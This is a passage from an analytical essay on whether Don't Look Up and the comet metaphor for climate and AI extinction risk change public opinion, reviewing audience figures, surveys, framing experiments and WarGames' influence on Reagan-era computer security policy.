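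Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. The subtitle of Marcus's article calls the warnings "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", which assumes that they are false, just as "denial" assumes that they are true. Marcus is fairer in the article itself, where he defends Coxon against false stories about his career and says that some of Coxon's claims are true, some are speculative and some are outside his expertise.

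Still, the comparison is fair to people who laugh at a warning without arguing against it, since even a mistaken warning should be answered with reasons. It is also fair to people who accept the danger and then find an excuse. Several of Tegmark's headings describe such excuses, including that the asteroid is too valuable to deflect or that nobody can avoid it. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone should be able to explain why they are doing less than they would about an asteroid with the same odds. It is reasonable to ask Hubinger this, but Narayanan and Kapoor would ask where the 10 percent came from.

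## Is there evidence that the film or the comparison changes minds?

A huge audience watched *Don't Look Up*, but only a few researchers seem to have studied how it affected people's opinions. None could fully separate the film's influence from what viewers already believed. Direct evidence about the comet comparison is even scarcer. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other metaphors and on news stories about AI and extinction.

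### The size of the audience

Netflix's *Global Top 10* (2022) lists 359.8 million hours of viewing for *Don't Look Up* in its first 28 days, just behind the heist comedy *Red Notice* with 364 million. The film lasts 2 hours and 18 minutes, so that equals about 156 million complete viewings. Skeptical Science's *The phenomenon of 'Don't Look Up' (Part 2)* made the same calculation after three weeks and got a high-end estimate of 140 million. That was 51 million more than the number of people who bought tickets for *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which global warming sets off a sudden ice age.

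The number of viewings can differ from the number of people who watched. A family of four watching together counts as one viewing, a person who watches twice counts as two, and two people who each stop halfway count as one between them.

Most of the viewing also happened soon after the film's release. *Have You Watched All of Netflix's Top 10 Most Popular Movies?* (Lee, 2025) ranks it fourth among Netflix's films, with 171.4 million views in its first 91 days, roughly nine-tenths of them in the first 28. *Did CODA's Best Picture Win Drive More Viewers to Apple TV+?* (The Streamable, 2022) reports an estimate by the measurement company Samba TV that 10.3 million American households, about one in 13, had watched the film by late March 2022. The Oscar nominations in February added only about 6 percent to the earlier total. Samba TV extrapolates from a panel of 3 million households and misses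 anyone who watches on a phone or computer, so the true figure was probably higher.

These figures don't show that the film persuaded anybody. Some people watched it for the cast, but people who already worry about the climate are more likely to choose a film they have heard is about climate change. If a survey finds that viewers are more worried than other people, the difference may only reflect who chose to watch.

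The Conversation's *Don't Look Up shows bashing people over the head with facts* makes the more modest claim that the film drew attention to climate change whether people loved or hated it. Audiences tend to consider a subject more important when the media cover it more, which researchers call agenda-setting. DiCaprio had already drawn attention to climate change with his 2016 Oscar speech. Tweets about climate change rose by 636 percent that day, although traditional news coverage showed no clear increase. But people who tweet about a subject may not have changed their minds about it.

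### What viewers told researchers

The most substantial study is Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, which uses a nationally representative survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022. They tested whether the film's viewers were more concerned about climate change, more motivated to act and more supportive of climate policy than people who hadn't seen it. They also measured "narrative transportation", or being absorbed in a story. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who were deeply engaged with the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes.

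That finding is encouraging for McKay, but it applies only to viewers who got caught up in the film. People who already feared climate change would probably find the story more absorbing, so their attitudes may have produced the engagement. To find out, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they watched, or randomly assign who watched.

John Marshall and Jessica Lu of Potential Energy, a climate messaging group, reported a much less encouraging result in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, which drew on a national survey with more than 2,700 responses. Among people who watched the film, support for immediate government action on climate rose by 1 percent for Democrats and 9 percent for independents, but fell by 15 percent for Republicans.

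Their short summary doesn't explain how they measured the change, so it is hard to know how seriously to take it. The sample size allows a rough check. Suppose that a fifth of the respondents had seen the film and that three in ten were Republicans. Marshall and Lu would then have had about 160 Republican viewers to compare with about 650 other Republicans. If opinion was evenly split, the margin of error on the difference would be

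1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 160 + 0.25 ÷ 650) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

If their figures are also in percentage points, the fall among Republicans is probably too large to be due to chance. The rise among independents could be due to chance, and the change among Democrats is indistinguishable from zero.

Self-selection doesn't easily explain the Republican result either. Republicans who choose to watch a climate satire with Leonardo DiCaprio are probably more worried about the climate than other Republicans, which would push the figure up. Some may have watched it because they expected to dislike it, though.

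The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other. A few Republicans may have been absorbed by the story and become more worried, while a larger number dismissed it and became less worried. Still, I would trust a randomised experiment with 300 people more than either survey.

In *Eudaimonic entertainment as new enlightenment* (2022), Bilandzic and Blessing describe a pilot survey on what viewers thought the film was for. A month after its release, they recruited 76 German-speaking viewers, with an average age of 25, through mailing lists and social media. Each person completed the sentence "The film wants me to...", and 62 percent of the answers mentioned thinking critically in some form. Many named no particular subject, while others named politics, the media, climate change or COVID.

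The researchers stress that this study measured what viewers thought McKay wanted them to do, not whether they did it. But the answers are relevant to Scott Alexander's complaint that the film gives muddled advice about whom to trust. One woman thought she was meant to "Check news sources, make up your own mind, and listen to science". This is sensible advice, but she can't follow all of it if she disagrees with the scientists.

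Pulsar, a company that sells analysis of online conversations, also concluded from social media posts in *The audiences loving (& hating) Don't Look Up* that audiences liked the film better than critics did. It found film buffs and socialists among both the film's fans and its detractors. The company gives no sample size and didn't measure anyone's views on the climate, and people who post about a film usually have strong feelings about it. More usefully, Pulsar noticed that within weeks people were using the title for complaints they already had about unrelated subjects, including Britain's handling of COVID.

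### Jokes about the other side

If the fall in support among Republicans is real, it is what several people had feared. Climate Outreach doubted that the film's caricatures would bring people together. It noted that the crowds chanting "don't look up" deliberately echo Trump's rallies, with their chants of "lock her up" and "build the wall", and that McKay presents the crowds as brainwashed fanatics.

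The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argued at a Harvard discussion of the film that comedy backfires when it belittles people whose help you need, according to Harvard Gazette's *Mixed reviews for Don't Look Up at Harvard event* (2022). He also objected to treating climate change as a battle between enlightened elites and "morons", because even well-informed leaders find the problem extraordinarily difficult.

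John Reisman, a film-maker who works on climate communication, predicted both effects in a comment on Schmidt's RealClimate post nine days after the film reached Netflix. He thought it might raise recognition of the problem a little, but would probably also harden many right-wing viewers in their belief that climate change is a hoax. (He had spent 20 years trying to finance a film that would win conservatives over, so he wasn't a neutral judge.)

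McKay could reply that no pointed political film pleases everyone, and that he wanted to energise people who were already worried. That is a reasonable aim, but the survey by Marshall and Lu offers little evidence that the film achieved it, since Democrats' views hardly changed. Their support may already have been too high to rise much, and a question about government action wouldn't detect whether someone who already supported it had started campaigning.

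### What other climate films have done

*The Day After Tomorrow* is the closest comparison, because it was also a hit about a sudden disaster that scientists foresee and politicians ignore. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz reported on a survey of 529 American adults conducted after the film's release, 139 of whom had seen it. Among viewers, 83 percent were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of the others. Viewers were also more likely to think of the climate as a system that can cross a threshold and change abruptly, so the film may have affected how they imagined the danger as well as how much they feared it.

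Leiserowitz's study had the same problem with self-selection. He adjusted for demographic and political differences between the groups, but adjustment can't remove every difference between people who buy a ticket and people who don't. He also found no sign that the film had shifted opinion in the country as a whole. Only about a tenth of American adults had seen it, so if it made them 11 percentage points more likely to be concerned, national concern would rise by about one point, which an ordinary poll can't detect.

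By the same arithmetic, even if 15 percent of American adults watched *Don't Look Up* and it affected them as strongly, national concern would have risen by less than two points. Polls can therefore miss a film's real effect on its viewers, even when it has a record audience.

Randomised experiments avoid the self-selection problem, but the available ones used other films. McCormick, Aldous and Yarbrough, in *Joy*, randomly assigned 352 Americans to watch a clip from *The Crown*, *Promised Land* or *Thank You for the Rain*. Four weeks later, they asked what each person had recently done for the environment, such as contacting an official or talking to a friend. People who had felt joy while watching reported more action, as did people who had felt fear, though to a lesser degree. The researchers did not randomly assign these feelings, so joyful viewers may simply be more active people. They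 also excluded people who denied climate change, whom a persuasive film would most need to reach.

McCormick and colleagues tracked people for a month because most studies measure a film's effects only right after viewing. The few that follow viewers for longer suggest that early effects fade. Since most viewers saw *Don't Look Up* within a few weeks of its release, any effect on them may have faded before Merry and Payne ran their survey in the spring.

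A British experiment, *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, measured donations rather than opinions. Video stories about people deliberately taking climate action in the present increased donations to environmental causes. Written fiction did no better than scientific information.

Unlike those videos, *Don't Look Up* shows nobody taking an action that works. Bilandzic and Blessing point out that, according to a standard theory of learning, audiences copy behaviour they see succeed, but everyone who tries to save the Earth in this film dies. Schmidt thought that telling people they are all doomed "accomplishes nothing", because the point of a warning is that somebody can still act on it. He noted that the producers directed viewers to a website listing things they could do, mostly as individuals. The website may have helped, but viewers had to finish the film, still want to do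 something and then look for it.

### Metaphors and extinction headlines

People can also make the comet comparison without showing the film, as Tegmark did in Time. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) against Climate Change* (2017), Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau tested whether a metaphor alone can affect how people think about the climate. They gave about 3,000 Americans a short news article that described a "war" against climate change, a "race" against it or simply the "issue" of climate change. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than people who read about a race, and were more willing to change their behaviour to save energy.

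The experiment gives the comet comparison some indirect support, since a comet, like a war, suggests mortal danger, and changing a few words made a difference. But readers answered right after reading the article, and it is easy to say you will use less energy. The experiment also can't show whether a metaphor gives people a more accurate idea of the problem. A comparison could make readers more worried about climate change and also convince them that it has a single deadline, as critics of McKay's comet feared.

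For AI, the most relevant experiments are by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who tested the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. In general, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

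These experiments are large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't pick a convenient result afterwards. The results are good evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed amount of worry about AI. They don't show what happens in a newsroom or a legislature, where time is limited, and reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from years of coverage.

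Neither set of experiments used a comet or an asteroid. A direct test of Tegmark's opening would be inexpensive. One group would read that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI, and another would read the same claim after a paragraph about an asteroid with the same odds. The researchers should ask both groups how worried they are, how likely they think the disaster is, whether they expect it to be sudden and whether they think anyone knows how to prevent it. If the asteroid made people more worried only because it led them to think that scientists had calculated the danger, it would have persuaded them by misinforming them.

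### The film that reached the president

Sirota cites *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, as a film that did change policy. He told Shapira that laws such as the Computer Security Act came soon after the film frightened President Reagan.

The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in more detail in *Dark Territory* (2016), his history of cyberwar. Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons, he described the plot to his advisers and some members of Congress. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

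In September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, a national policy on the security of computers and telecommunications. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting American systems. The link between the film and the directive is unusually clear, although officials worked for 15 months in between.

Sirota's account of the Computer Security Act of 1987 is too simple, because the act was partly a correction of the policy that the film had helped to inspire. Many members of Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency so much influence over civilian computers, so the act gave responsibility for the government's unclassified civilian systems to the National Bureau of Standards instead.

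*WarGames* was more directly connected to the first federal law against computer crime, which Congress passed in 1984. Members of a House subcommittee watched a clip at a hearing in September 1983, and a House report on the legislation cited the film's realistic picture of a home computer dialling into other machines. But that summer the FBI had also tracked down the 414s, young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. With a real case to discuss, Congress might well have acted without the film.

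These measures dealt with outsiders breaking in, not with a government handing its launch decisions to a machine, which was the danger Sirota emphasised to Shapira.

*WarGames* probably had a large influence on when the government acted, but much less on what it did. Experts already understood the problem. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about the security of shared computers in 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him. The film brought his warning to Reagan, and that one viewer was enough because he could order a general to investigate. Tens of millions of people watched *Don't Look Up*, but no leader is known to have responded to it with a question like Reagan's.

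Sirota doubts that a film could do the same today. He told Shapira that it was hard to imagine one "grabbing everybody by the lapels", and blamed a noisy media environment in which people can't agree on basic facts. He may be right, but Reagan's question was also unusually easy to answer. Vessey needed only a week to establish that outsiders could get into military computers, and the first remedies threatened no major industry. A president who asked the same question about climate change would get a clear answer about the danger and a list of expensive remedies. If he asked whether AI could kill everyone, his advisers could give him estimates from close to zero to 99.99 percent, and they would be unable to establish in a week which was right.
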